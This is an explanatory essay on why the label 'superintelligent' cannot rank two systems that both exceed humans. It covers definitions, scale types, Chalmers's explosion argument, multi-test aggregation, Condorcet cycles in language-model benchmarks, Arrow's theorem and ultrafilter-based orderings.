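# Why "superintelligent" does not rank two systems, and the measures proposed to replace it

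## What does "superintelligent" mean, and what does comparing two things require?

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. In principle it could be biological, or a well-organised society of people, though most writers now use the word for artificial intelligence (AI). The word separates systems that far surpass people from everything else, but it does not rank the systems within that group. It therefore does not help someone who is choosing between two superintelligent systems, or worrying about which of two countries has the stronger one, and wants to know which is ahead and by how much.

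### The definitions

The classic definition comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that an ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. This requires that one ultraintelligent machine can be better than another, but his definition provides no way to tell which is better.

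The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, called an intellect superintelligent if it "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in virtually all the domains that matter to us. His definition is looser than Good's because it covers intellects of any kind, not only machines, and because "virtually all" lets a superintelligence have some weak spots.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report published in June 2026 and since revised, gives a much more demanding definition. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as roughly matching the median human on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as having superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, do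 not count as ASI because each is superhuman in only one domain.

They then require an ASI to outperform a large group of experts, not just an individual. The group consists of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem, with the technology and cultural artefacts (such as textbooks) that existed in 2010. That is roughly equivalent to a whole specialised research field or a large corporation. With thirty thousand people, the total is three hundred thousand person-years of expert work.

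The definition fixes technology at 2010 because people do better with better tools, so a standard of "whatever humans can do" would otherwise rise with every invention. In the extreme case, humans could match an ASI at anything by building an ASI and giving it the problem. Genewein and colleagues judge that ten years and 2010 technology would not be enough to do this. Nobody is going to assemble thirty thousand experts under 2010 conditions for virtually every human task, so deciding whether a system meets the standard means judging what such a group would have achieved.

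They make no finer distinctions among levels of AGI or ASI, because their report does not need any. This seems reasonable, since they want to know how AI might get from one to the other. They would place systems that match human experts across the board, without exceeding them, between the two. They also believe that capability is a continuum, and they assume, as Good did, that some superintelligences are more capable than others. They take their inspiration from the Legg-Hutter score, which is an agent's expected reward over all computable environments, with simpler environments weighted more, and they write of "more and more powerful ASIs" approaching a theoretical limit. But they have no practical way to compare these systems. They list as an unsolved problem how to measure progress in general intelligence beyond the human level with a finite benchmark, that is, a fixed set of test tasks.

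### What the definitions leave open

None of these definitions lists the tasks it covers. Good's refers to all intellectual activities and the others to virtually all domains, where "virtually" allows exceptions without specifying which or how many. A system that is hopeless at composing music and another that is hopeless at drafting contracts might both qualify as superintelligent. There is also no agreed way to count domains. Chess could be its own domain or just one part of a board games domain. Genewein and colleagues mention narrowing the set to tasks of "current and future human interest", but somebody would still have to decide what interests humans and how much weight to give each interest.

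The human standard varies too. Good compared machines with the cleverest person at each activity. Bostrom wrote only "humans", which could mean a typical adult, the best specialist or perhaps everyone together. A system that easily beats every individual mathematician, lawyer and engineer and loses to a well-run research field is ultraintelligent by Good's definition but not ASI by DeepMind's.

The definitions are also vague about how large the margin over humans must be. Good writes "far", Bostrom "greatly", and Genewein and colleagues "a clear step change". None of them gives a number, and it is hard to see how they could. In sprinting, one could require a time twenty per cent below the human record, but there is no agreed unit for stating such a margin in proving theorems or advising a government.

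Resources get the least attention. Good and Bostrom do not mention them in their definitions. DeepMind's definition specifies how many people the machine is compared with, for how many years and with what technology, but it sets no matching limit on the machine, and the report allows a single ASI to consist of millions of instances running in parallel. One system could outdo the thirty thousand experts overnight on a small cluster of computers, while another might need a year and the electricity supply of a small country. Both would be ASIs, although most people would want to know which of the two they were dealing with.

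### The word in official use

This looseness did little harm while the word was used mainly by philosophers and forecasters, but companies and governments now use it too. Ilya Sutskever, formerly of OpenAI, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and Meta set up its Superintelligence Labs a year later. On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary set of commitments to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. The accord does not appear to define the term, which the two-page text uses only in its title, according to the Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*.

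The executive order that Trump signed the same day does define the term. He told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they would have written "Artificial Intelligence", and the order gives the new term exactly the same scope that American law gives the old one. The Hindustan Times printed the full text in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, a legal summary in Mondaq, explains that the scope includes machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that humans define. On a plain reading, this includes a program that recommends films. The order also requires a presidential adviser to propose a new definition by late November 2026, but only Congress can change the statute, as the law firm Arnold & Porter noted in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

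Trump described the technology as a contest when he said at the White House, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins." IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that he also predicted a winner, a loser and probably no second place. That prediction makes sense only if somebody can tell who is ahead, and a definition of superintelligence doesn't provide a way to do that.

### Threshold terms and orders

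"Superintelligent" is a threshold term, meaning that it applies to everything above some line but doesn't rank the things above it. "Millionaire" works the same way. A woman with two million pounds and a woman with two hundred billion are both millionaires, and to rank them we have to compare how much money they have. It is much less clear whether intelligence has an equivalent that we could use to rank two superintelligent systems.

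A ranking can be of two kinds. In a total order one can compare any two items: for every pair *a* and *b*, either *a* stands at least as high as *b*, or *b* stands at least as high as *a*. Exam ranks work like this. Pick any two candidates from the list and one of them came higher, unless they tied. (Mathematicians call a ranking with ties a total preorder, but the distinction makes no difference to the argument.)

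In a partial order, some pairs have no ranking. For example, we can count one suitcase as bigger than another if the other fits inside it. A trunk is then bigger than a cabin bag, because the bag fits inside the trunk. But a long flat case and a short deep one may not fit inside each other, and then neither is bigger. They are not equal either. If they were, a small increase in the size of one would break the tie, just as an extra mark on appeal breaks a tie between two exam candidates. But if the long flat case grows by a centimetre, neither case fits inside the other, so they remain unranked.

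Both kinds of order have to be transitive, meaning that if *a* is above *b* and *b* is above *c*, then *a* is above *c*. Rock, paper, scissors fails this condition, so the three can't be ranked even though every pair has a winner.

### Kinds of scale

An order shows which system is ahead but not by how much. Measuring the distance takes numbers, and how much information they carry depends on how people assign them. In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by how freely their values can be renumbered without losing information, and three of his types matter for intelligence. A claim based on a scale is meaningful only if it stays true under every renumbering the scale allows.

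Exam ranks form an ordinal scale, which means the numbers show only order. Suppose the top three candidates scored 91, 90 and 55. Their ranks, 1, 2 and 3, are evenly spaced, although the first two candidates are one mark apart and the second and third are 35 marks apart. Any other numbers in the same order, such as 1, 10 and 11, would work just as well as ranks, so the differences between ranks mean nothing.

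Celsius temperature is an interval scale. The step from 10 to 20 degrees is the same size as the step from 20 to 30, and the steps are also equal in Fahrenheit, where the three temperatures are 50, 68 and 86. The permitted renumberings have the form *x* → *ax* + *b*, with *a* positive; for Fahrenheit, *a* is 1.8 and *b* is 32. Ratios can change under these renumberings. Twenty is twice 10, but 68 is only 1.36 times 50, so it is a mistake to call a day of 20 degrees twice as hot as a day of 10. Zero on the Celsius scale is the freezing point of water, not an absence of heat.

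Length is measured on a ratio scale because it has a true zero. A two-metre plank is twice as long as a one-metre plank, whether they are measured in metres or in feet (about 6.56 and 3.28). The only renumbering allowed is a change of unit, *x* → *ax*.

Claims about intelligence divide in the same way. Saying that one system is more intelligent than another requires only an ordinal scale. Even a partial order is enough if it ranks those two systems. A total order is necessary only if every pair must be comparable.

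Ranks can sometimes show that one system is further ahead than another. If A ranks above B and B ranks above C, then A is further ahead of C than B is, because the gap between A and C includes the gap between B and C. But people usually want to compare gaps in different parts of the ranking, such as whether this year's best system improved on last year's by more than last year's improved on the one before. That comparison needs an interval scale. Good's phrase "far surpass" raises the same difficulty, because "far" describes the size of a gap.

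Saying that one system is "twice as intelligent" as another requires a ratio scale, which has a true zero. It is not obvious what zero intelligence would be, or that two people would pick the same point. IQ scores do not provide a true zero. Test designers set the average at 100 by convention, so a score of 140 does not represent twice the intelligence of a score of 70. Time and money do have true zeros, so we can meaningfully say that one system finishes the same task in half the time or at half the cost of another, but this does not make it twice as intelligent.

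The difference between scales matters for forecasts as well. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines better hardware, higher spending and more efficient algorithms, is growing about tenfold a year. Compute has a true zero, so "tenfold" has a clear meaning. They then suggest that capabilities might grow linearly in response, exponentially, or somewhere in between. If capability scores only rank systems, these possibilities can't be distinguished. For example, if the best systems in successive years score 10, 100 and 1,000, taking logarithms changes the scores to 1, 2 and 3 but keeps the order the same. Forecasting exponential rather than linear growth in capability therefore requires at least an interval scale, and forecasting that capability will double every year requires a ratio scale.

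## Why does the label not say which of two systems is ahead?

Suppose an exam has a pass mark of 100 and the examiners publish only who passed and who failed. Anna scored 104 and Ben scored 190. Both are listed as passing, so readers cannot tell that Ben did far better. The list would look the same if their scores were swapped or if both had scored 150.

Likewise, if systems A and B are both above the line for superintelligence, the label applies to both, whether one is ahead or they are level. It ranks two systems only when one is above the line and the other below, and even then it does not show how far apart they are. Exam candidates with 99 and 101 marks get different results although they are two marks apart, while Anna and Ben get the same result although they are 86 marks apart.

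Once half the systems in a group are superintelligent, the label also ranks fewer pairs as more systems qualify. Ten systems make 45 pairs. If five are superintelligent, the label ranks the 25 pairs in which one system is superintelligent and the other is not. If nine are superintelligent, it ranks nine pairs, and if all ten are, it ranks none.

### Vagueness, coarseness and the missing dimension

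The label "superintelligent" has three separate faults, and a sharper definition would fix only the first. It is vague, because no further information about a system would settle some borderline cases. It is coarse, because it doesn't rank the systems in the top class. It also leaves the dimension unspecified, because it doesn't name a quantity that a superintelligent system has more of.

"Superintelligent" is more like "athletic" than like "millionaire". "Millionaire" is coarse, but it has a sharp cutoff and everyone knows that it measures money. "Athletic" is harder to fix because a weightlifter and a marathon runner may both be athletic, and we would have to decide whether we cared about strength or endurance before ranking them.

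Vagueness matters least when both systems are well above the line, because it affects only those near it. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) shows how little is gained by removing it. The scale takes its name from an astronomer who graded civilisations by their energy use, and one condition for its superintelligence level is that a system beats groups of human experts on families of tasks, under the same limits on infrastructure and price. For each family, the margin is

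*m* = (*q*<sub>A</sub> − *q*<sub>H</sub>) / *σ*,

where *q*<sub>A</sub> is the average quality of the system's work, *q*<sub>H</sub> is the average quality of the experts' work and *σ* is the standard error of the difference. The system passes on a family if *m* reaches a fixed value, for example 2, which corresponds to roughly 95 per cent confidence. Its coverage is the share of families on which it passes.

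That leaves very little vagueness, but two systems with margins of 2.1 and 40 on every family both have a coverage of 1. Keeping the margins wouldn't solve this, because *σ* shrinks as the number of tasks grows. With four times as many tasks and the same average lead, *σ* halves and *m* doubles. The margin measures how confident we can be that a system is ahead of the experts, not how far ahead it is.

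Even a precise definition may compare machines only with people. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) defines a general AI as superhuman if it outperforms the human player in at least one game, the human never outperforms it in any game, and human experts never judge its strategy to be below average. A machine that beats people at chess and ties with them at everything else could qualify, and so could one that beats them at every game. The definition doesn't cover how the two machines would do against each other.

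The missing dimension needs a different solution, which is to name what one wants to measure. The word "agent" also leaves the dimension unstated. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, point out that people use it for a system that uses software tools, for one that pursues a goal through many steps on its own, and for one that adapts its behaviour over time. They instead group measurements under five dimensions: interaction with the environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and consistency over time. Researchers can measure systems on each dimension, though the rankings can differ from one dimension to the next.

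Finally, a label that is too coarse can be made finer by adding more pass marks. If the examiners add pass marks at 120, 140, 160 and 180, Anna and Ben land in different classes, and with enough pass marks the classes form a measuring scale. But the examiners can do this only because the candidates already have scores. Several writers have tried to draw distinctions within or above superintelligence, and the question for each is whether those distinctions are based on anything like a score.

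### Attempts to grade superintelligence

Bostrom's book describes three forms of superintelligence. The wiki of the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, defines them in the entries *Speed superintelligence*, *Collective superintelligence* and *Quality superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and its overall performance across many very general domains vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent". *Superintelligence 5*, a post for an online reading group on the book, compares them to bakers, who can be better by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better cakes.

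These three kinds of superintelligence help specify the missing dimension by separating three things that "better" could mean, but they don't rank a speed superintelligence above or below a collective one. Which did better would probably depend on the job. A fast system suits a long calculation in which each step needs the result of the last, while a large collective suits a job that splits into thousands of independent parts.

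We can sometimes rank two systems within a single form. Speed has a true zero, so a system running at 10,000 times human speed is a hundred times as fast as one running at 100 times human speed. The figure of 10,000 is an estimate of what physics and present hardware allow, not a measurement of any system. It comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They note that transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest biological neurons fire about a hundred times a second. Even if it took a thousand transistor operations to do the work of one firing, a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person.

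They also expect improvements in the quality of an AI's thinking, but they give no number for those, and it is hard to see what one would measure. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an online essay, calls Bostrom's treatment of the nature of intelligence the biggest problem with his argument. This problem makes quality superintelligence the hardest kind to rank, because "qualitatively much more intelligent" uses the notion we wanted to measure. Collectives are a little easier to rank because we can count their members, but a hundred good intellects may well outperform a thousand mediocre ones.

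The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020) argues in *Human ≠ AGI* that AGI and superintelligence are the same thing rather than separate grades. He calls an agent general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. Humans fail this test because there are tasks that no human could learn in a lifetime. A truly general AI could be faster than a human, work as a group and do things that humans can't, which covers all three of Bostrom's forms of superintelligence. Under Yampolskiy's definition, any two truly general systems can learn the same things. But they could still differ in how long they take to learn something and how much electricity they use, which would matter to a customer choosing between them.

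In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers defines three levels of machine intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, which he also calls superintelligence, is far above the human level, "say, at least as far beyond the most intelligent human" as that human is beyond a mouse.

AI+ requires only an order, but AI++ compares two distances, so whether a system qualifies depends on how we assign scores. If the mouse scores 1 and the most intelligent human scores 100, AI++ starts 99 points above the human, at 199. If we replace every score with its base-10 logarithm, the order stays the same, but the mouse scores 0 and the human 2, so AI++ starts at 4. A machine at 199 on the first scale is superintelligent, but it scores only about 2.3 on the second, well below the threshold.

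Chalmers writes that his argument for an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever more intelligent machines, assumes that intelligence can be compared between systems. He also grants that if the argument works on one measure of intelligence, there will almost certainly be a rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. He responds by using only measures that agree well enough with our intuitions. That seems fair for comparing mice and people, but it is less helpful for two machines that both far surpass us, because few people have any intuition about how far apart those machines are. His term "AI++" is also a threshold, so it doesn't rank two systems that both pass it, just as "superintelligent" doesn't.

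Google DeepMind's levels of AGI come closer to a scale with defined thresholds. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, proposed them partly as a common language for comparing models. An Emerging system is equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better. A Competent system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert system the 90th and an Exceptional system the 99th. A Superhuman system "outperforms 100% of humans". The levels apply separately to narrow and general systems, and a general system at the Superhuman level is an artificial superintelligence. The proposal does not specify which tasks a general system has to master, or what proportion of them.

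On a single task, the share of skilled people that a system outperforms can rank systems, at least up to the 99th percentile. A system at the 95th percentile is ahead of one at the 60th. But a system that barely beats the best human and one that easily beats every human both outperform 100 per cent of people, so this measure can't show which of two superintelligent systems is ahead.

The top level for narrow systems already has this problem. It contains Stockfish, a chess program; AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself; and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. We could compare Stockfish and AlphaZero by having them play each other, but the level doesn't show which is better. It isn't clear what it would mean for AlphaFold to be ahead of Stockfish. Morris and colleagues add that a superintelligence might have skills that no human has, such as communicating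 with animals. If humans can't do this at all, a machine that recognises three whale calls and a machine that can hold a conversation with a whale both outperform 100 per cent of humans.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a more detailed follow-up from DeepMind, proposes testing systems on ten cognitive faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition. A large, representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would do the same tasks, and each system's profile would show the percentage of the sample it outperforms on each faculty. The profile specifies the abilities being compared, which the label leaves out. At the top of the scale, the paper describes a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties, so it stops at much the same point as the earlier work.

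A stronger test is to match or beat the best person in the sample on every faculty, but the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. The maximum also depends on who takes part, since a larger sample is more likely to include somebody exceptional. Two systems that both beat the best human score on every faculty would have the same percentiles. Their task scores might still differ if the tasks were hard enough, but then those scores would rank the systems and the human sample would add nothing.

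Some authors put further levels above the human one. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) has a Superhuman level, at which AI can fully replace humans in real-world tasks, and above it an Ultimate level, at which AI no longer needs human effort to develop. This separates some superhuman systems from others by how they develop, not by how well they perform. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay that argues against building superintelligence, gives a "bare baseline" for it: lots of AGIs, each much more capable than the top human expert, running at 100 times human speed with enormous memory and excellent coordination. The essay adds that "it goes up from there", but apart from speed there are no units for measuring how far up a given system has gone.

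### The case for doing without a finer measure

Many purposes don't require ranking superintelligences, though. Genewein and colleagues argue that the exact thresholds for AGI and ASI matter little for studying the path from one to the other, as long as the gap between them is large.

The paper also considers a higher bar, under which a system is an ASI if adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference to its performance. It keeps the lower bar, partly because the higher one could lead people to overlook that humans are still needed to get outputs that humans find worthwhile. Either bar would serve the paper's purpose, but neither would show which of two systems that meet it is ahead.

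*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from DeepMind, argues that AI progress probably won't stop at the level of the most capable humans. AI already surpasses the best people in some narrow domains, and its capabilities have so far risen with computing power, which could keep growing. Readers can accept or reject that prediction without a scale for measuring capability above the human level.

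In another part of their supplement, *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that over thirty years humans won seventy-seven Nobel Prizes in Chemistry and chimpanzees won none. Something clearly separates the two species, whether or not anyone can define it, and they suggest using "intelligence" as a label for it. They also argue that the danger of superintelligence doesn't depend on a definition, just as a forest fire will burn people who know nothing about the chemistry of combustion.

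If a system could outwit all of humanity, it would be little comfort that nobody could measure its lead. But humans and chimpanzees are easy to rank because the gap between them is so large, and asking which of two superintelligent systems is ahead may be more like asking which of two Nobel laureates is cleverer. The answer could still matter. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that human groups, such as the Spanish conquistadors, have repeatedly used relatively small advantages in science, technology and planning to dominate other groups. Small advantages might also decide a conflict between two superintelligent systems.

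Chalmers's defence is the most careful, because he tries to replace the concept of intelligence with two capacities, *G* and *H*. *G* is self-amplifying, meaning that when a system has more of it, the system's ability to create successors with *G* rises at least in proportion. *H* is something we care about, and a large enough increase in *G* increases it. For example, *G* might be programming ability and *H* some kind of reasoning.

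Suppose we can build a system with 1.1 times our own *G*. Its ability to build successors is at least 1.1 times ours, so it can build a system with at least 1.1 times its own *G*, and so on. After *n* generations *G* has grown by a factor of at least 1.1<sup>*n*</sup>, which passes 100 at the 49th generation, and *H* grows with it. Chalmers adds the condition that nothing, such as a war or a decision to stop, prevents this.

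The argument would fail without the proportionality. Chalmers considers a case in which a 10 per cent gain leads to a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Each system would still surpass its maker, but the total gain would never reach 22 per cent. So even if machines could design better machines, as Good claimed, that alone would not be enough to produce an explosion.

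Replacing intelligence with *G* is an improvement, because somebody who doubts that intelligence is a single thing can still accept that some programmers are better than others. But claims about proportional increases in *G* still require a scale. Chalmers's formal definition lets numbers measure a capacity as long as they put systems in the right order, though he notes that one might require more. Suppose that four successive systems have *G* scores of 1, 2, 4 and 8. Replacing each score *x* with 2 − 1/*x* keeps the order and gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875. On the first scale, *G* doubles every generation. On the second, if the pattern continues, *G* approaches 2 but never reaches it. The argument therefore still needs a scale, though not one of intelligence, and some reason to prefer that scale's units. For programming, one candidate is how much work of a fixed standard a system can finish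 in a day.

### Which claims survive without a scale

The label "superintelligent" is adequate for claims about crossing a threshold, such as DeepMind's prediction that AI will pass the most capable humans, or the warning that a system far beyond us could be deadly. Morris and colleagues suggest that the first nation to achieve ASI may gain a substantial geopolitical or military advantage, and we need only the dates on which each nation achieved it to know which was first. But the first nation may not stay ahead. If one country achieves ASI in March and another in June, the second may have the better system by September, even though both systems are superintelligent.

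If two systems are both above the threshold for superintelligence, the label doesn't show which is ahead. It also can't show that one system is twice as far ahead of us as another, or that intelligence grew exponentially, because those claims need at least an interval scale.

People who make claims of this last kind often have a scale in mind, but it usually measures something other than intelligence. Suppose the longest task that AI systems can complete goes from one hour to two and then to four in successive years. It makes sense to say that this length doubled each year, because hours have a true zero. To conclude that intelligence also doubled each year, one would have to show that intelligence rises in proportion to task length.

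## Can systems with different strengths be put in one order?

Task length is a single quantity, so it can rank any two systems. But a superintelligence has to surpass people in virtually every domain, and two systems can both do that while each beats the other in some domains. To say which is ahead overall, we have to combine their results on many kinds of task.

Suppose the best human scores 50 on each of three tests, and two systems, A and B, both do better.

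| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| A | 90 | 60 | 70 |
| B | 70 | 85 | 72 |

Each row is a capability profile, meaning a list of scores on separate kinds of task.

### Dominance

One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every task and better on at least one. A and B both dominate the best human, and we can say so without deciding how much each test matters. But neither dominates the other, because A is ahead on test 1 and B on tests 2 and 3. Dominance is therefore a partial order, which means it can leave two systems unranked, just as two suitcases can be shaped so that neither fits inside the other.

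Dominance ranks fewer pairs of systems as the number of tests grows. If two systems never tied and each test were an independent coin toss between them, one would dominate the other with probability 2 × (1/2)<sup>*n*</sup> for *n* tests, which is one in four for three tests and one in 512 for ten. In practice, a system that does well on one test usually does well on others, so dominance is more common than this. But a system that wins 999 tests and loses one still does not dominate its rival, and "virtually all domains" covers a great many tests.

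### Weights and units

The ranking of A and B by average score depends on the weight given to each test. With equal weights, B leads by 75.7 to 73.3. If test 1 counts double, A leads by 77.5 to 74.3. A leads whenever test 1 counts more than 1.35 times as much as each of the other tests.

The result of equal weighting depends on how the examiners divided up the tests, so it is not a neutral choice. Suppose they split test 1, which covers mathematics, into separate algebra and geometry tests, making four tests in all. If A scores 90 on both new tests and B scores 70 on both, an equal-weight average now puts A ahead, even though neither system has changed.

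The average also depends on how each test is scored. If A's score on test 1 were 190 instead of 90, the order on that test would still be A, B, human, but A's equal-weight average would rise to 106.7 and A would overtake B. If the scores on test 1 are only ordinal, 190 is as valid as 90, so the average can't show which system is ahead.

An interval scale on each test wouldn't fix this. Doubling every score on test 1 only changes the unit, but it gives A an average of 103.3 and B an average of 99. Choosing a test's unit has the same effect as choosing its weight. An average makes sense only if we can compare gaps on different tests, for example by saying that ten points in mathematics are worth as much as ten points in law.

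If every test has a true zero, we can multiply the scores instead of adding them. B then leads 428,400 to 378,000, and it stays ahead whatever units we use, because doubling the scores on one test doubles both products. But we still have to choose weights. If we count test 1 twice, by multiplying by its score twice, A leads by about 34 million to 30 million.

The same problem comes up outside AI. Hedden and Nebel, in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, call a concept multidimensional if how much it applies to something depends on several factors, or dimensions. How democratic a country is, for example, depends on its elections, voter turnout and protection of civil liberties, among other things. They focus on concepts whose dimensions may have different types of scale. Intelligence could easily be one of these, since we can measure how long a system takes to write a proof,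 but perhaps only rank proofs by elegance.

### Letting the tests vote

We could avoid these problems by counting wins and ignoring the size of the gaps. B beats A on two tests out of three, so B is ahead, and changing A's score of 90 to 190 makes no difference.

This works for two systems, but it can fail for three. Add a system C that scores 80, 90 and 65. The order on test 1 is A, C, B. On test 2 it is C, B, A, and on test 3 it is B, A, C. B is then above A on two tests, A is above C on two tests, and C is above B on two tests. All three systems dominate the best human, but they form a cycle like rock, paper, scissors, so majority voting can't rank them. (Cycles can also arise when systems play games against each other, for different reasons.)

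The Marquis de Condorcet described cycles of this kind among human voters in 1785. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found them in published results for language models on 57 subjects in MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. They treated measures such as accuracy, speed and length of output as the voters. In formal logic, GPT-4 was the most accurate of three models, followed by Qwen1.5 and then GPT-3.5. Qwen1.5 was the fastest, followed by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 had the shortest output, followed by GPT-4 and Qwen1.5. GPT-4 therefore beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. Gordienko and colleagues found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects when they searched through sets of three measures. This shows that cycles are easy to find, but not how often three measures chosen for other reasons would produce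 one.

Averaging each system's rank across the tests avoids cycles, but the order of two systems can then depend on which others are included. When only A and B are compared, B has the better average rank because it comes first twice and second once. Adding two weaker systems reverses this order. D scores 80, 55 and 55, and E scores 75, 52 and 52. A beats both of them on every test, but both beat B on test 1, where B drops from second place to fourth. B's ranks are now 4, 1 and 1, while A's are still 1, 2 and 2, so A has the better average.

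Gordienko and colleagues found this in real results too. They ranked 15 models on high-school world history. When they added Llama-2, which was less accurate than any of the 15, the order of Claude 3 Opus and GPT-3.5 reversed. Similar reversals occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects.

### Arrow's theorem

A cleverer voting rule can't avoid every such fault. D’Ambrosio and Hedden, in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, explore the analogy between combining the dimensions of a word and combining the preferences of voters, and economists have studied voters for a long time. The basic question, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains, is which procedures can turn people's separate preferences into one collective ordering. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that none can do so while meeting a few conditions that look hard to reject. Applied to AI systems and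 tests, the conditions are:

- The rule gives a total order of the systems, whatever orders the separate tests produce.
- If every test puts one system above another, the rule does too.
- How the rule ranks two systems depends only on how the tests order those two, and not on any other system.
- No single test always decides the result by itself.

With at least three systems and a finite number of tests greater than one, no rule meets all four conditions. Majority voting breaks the first condition because it can produce cycles. Average rank breaks the third, since D and E changed the order of A and B. A rule that uses only test 1 breaks the last.

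Dominance meets the last three conditions but fails the first, because it leaves some pairs unranked. The theorem doesn't apply to averaging scores, because averaging uses the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order, but it requires the scores to be in comparable units.

Majority voting still gives a proper ranking if the systems can be placed along a line so that, on each measure, one system does best and the others do worse the further they are from it in either direction. Gordienko and colleagues tried 3,486 combinations of models and measures, and in 1,426 of them this held in all 57 subjects. So majority voting sometimes works, but one has to check each group of systems, and A, B and C can't be arranged this way.

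### An election with infinitely many voters

Arrow's theorem applies only to a finite number of voters. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, uses infinitely many voters to define a total order of agents. The voters are environments, meaning anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and numerical rewards, such as a video game that shows a picture and awards points. Alexander leaves out randomness and requires every agent's total reward to be finite. Each environment votes for whichever of two agents earns more in it, or for a tie.

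A single environment would not be enough to rank agents. For any agent, however clever, there is another agent that ignores everything it observes but happens to make the same moves in the same order in that environment, and so earns the same reward.

To count the votes, we need a rule for which sets of environments are large enough to win. *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander and Pedersen, 2021) sets out four conditions for this rule. The empty set doesn't win. A winning set still wins if more environments are added to it. If a set doesn't win, the set of all environments outside it does. If two sets both win, their overlap also wins.

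Transitivity requires the overlap of two winning sets to be a winning set too. If A ranks above B in one winning set of environments and B ranks above C in another, A is certain to rank above C only in the environments that belong to both sets. The condition is strange because the overlap of two majorities can be tiny.

An example with three tests shows how this leads to Arrow's result. Suppose any two tests form a winning set, as in majority voting. The set of tests 1 and 2 and the set of tests 2 and 3 share only test 2, so test 2 alone must also be a winning set. By the same reasoning, so must test 1 alone. But these two sets share no tests, so the empty set would have to be a winning set too, which is not allowed. With finitely many tests, the only way to satisfy all four conditions is to let one test decide everything.

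With infinitely many environments, a collection of winning sets can meet the four conditions without letting any single environment decide the order. Mathematicians call a collection that meets the conditions an ultrafilter, and they call it free if no single environment wins by itself. Each free ultrafilter gives a total order of all Alexander's agents, with no cycles, and adding an agent never changes the order of two others. The size of a win doesn't affect the order either, so beating another agent by 10,000 in some environment counts no more than beating it by 0.00001. Alexander defends this by noting that for every environment there is another that differs only in having all its rewards multiplied by 10,000.

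But although free ultrafilters provably exist, logicians have shown that nobody can write one down. Alexander codes observations as whole numbers, so suppose A does better in every environment whose first observation is even, and B does better in all the rest. If there are infinitely many environments of each kind, some free ultrafilters make A the winner and others make B the winner, and the four conditions don't favour either. The method therefore replaces a choice of weights with a choice of ultrafilter, which is harder to specify.

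Alexander's method can also tie two systems when one dominates the other, even though dominance ranks so few pairs. Suppose a team waits for the first observation, then acts as A if it is even and as B if it is odd. The team does at least as well as A and B everywhere and beats each of them in infinitely many environments, so it dominates both. Yet Alexander proves that such a team always ties with one of its members.

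Alexander accepts that different ultrafilters can put the same two agents in opposite orders, and suggests that these ultrafilters may measure different types of intelligence. He wanted a definition simple enough to prove theorems about, and writes that his comparators are "not useful for doing concrete computations". The Legg-Hutter score instead gives each environment a definite weight, so those weights need a justification.

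### The case against any single scale

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that no choice of weights could be the right one. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. To put it on one scale, we would have to sort all tasks into types, weight each type by importance, score a system on each and combine the results. Suppose one such scoring model, Model X, gives a system an intelligence of 3.56. They claim there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different score.

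There is no definitive list of types of ability either. Working out the shapes and positions of objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but it isn't clear that this counts as the same ability as solving verbal puzzles. Yet if we leave vision out, we ignore a large part of most people's cognition.

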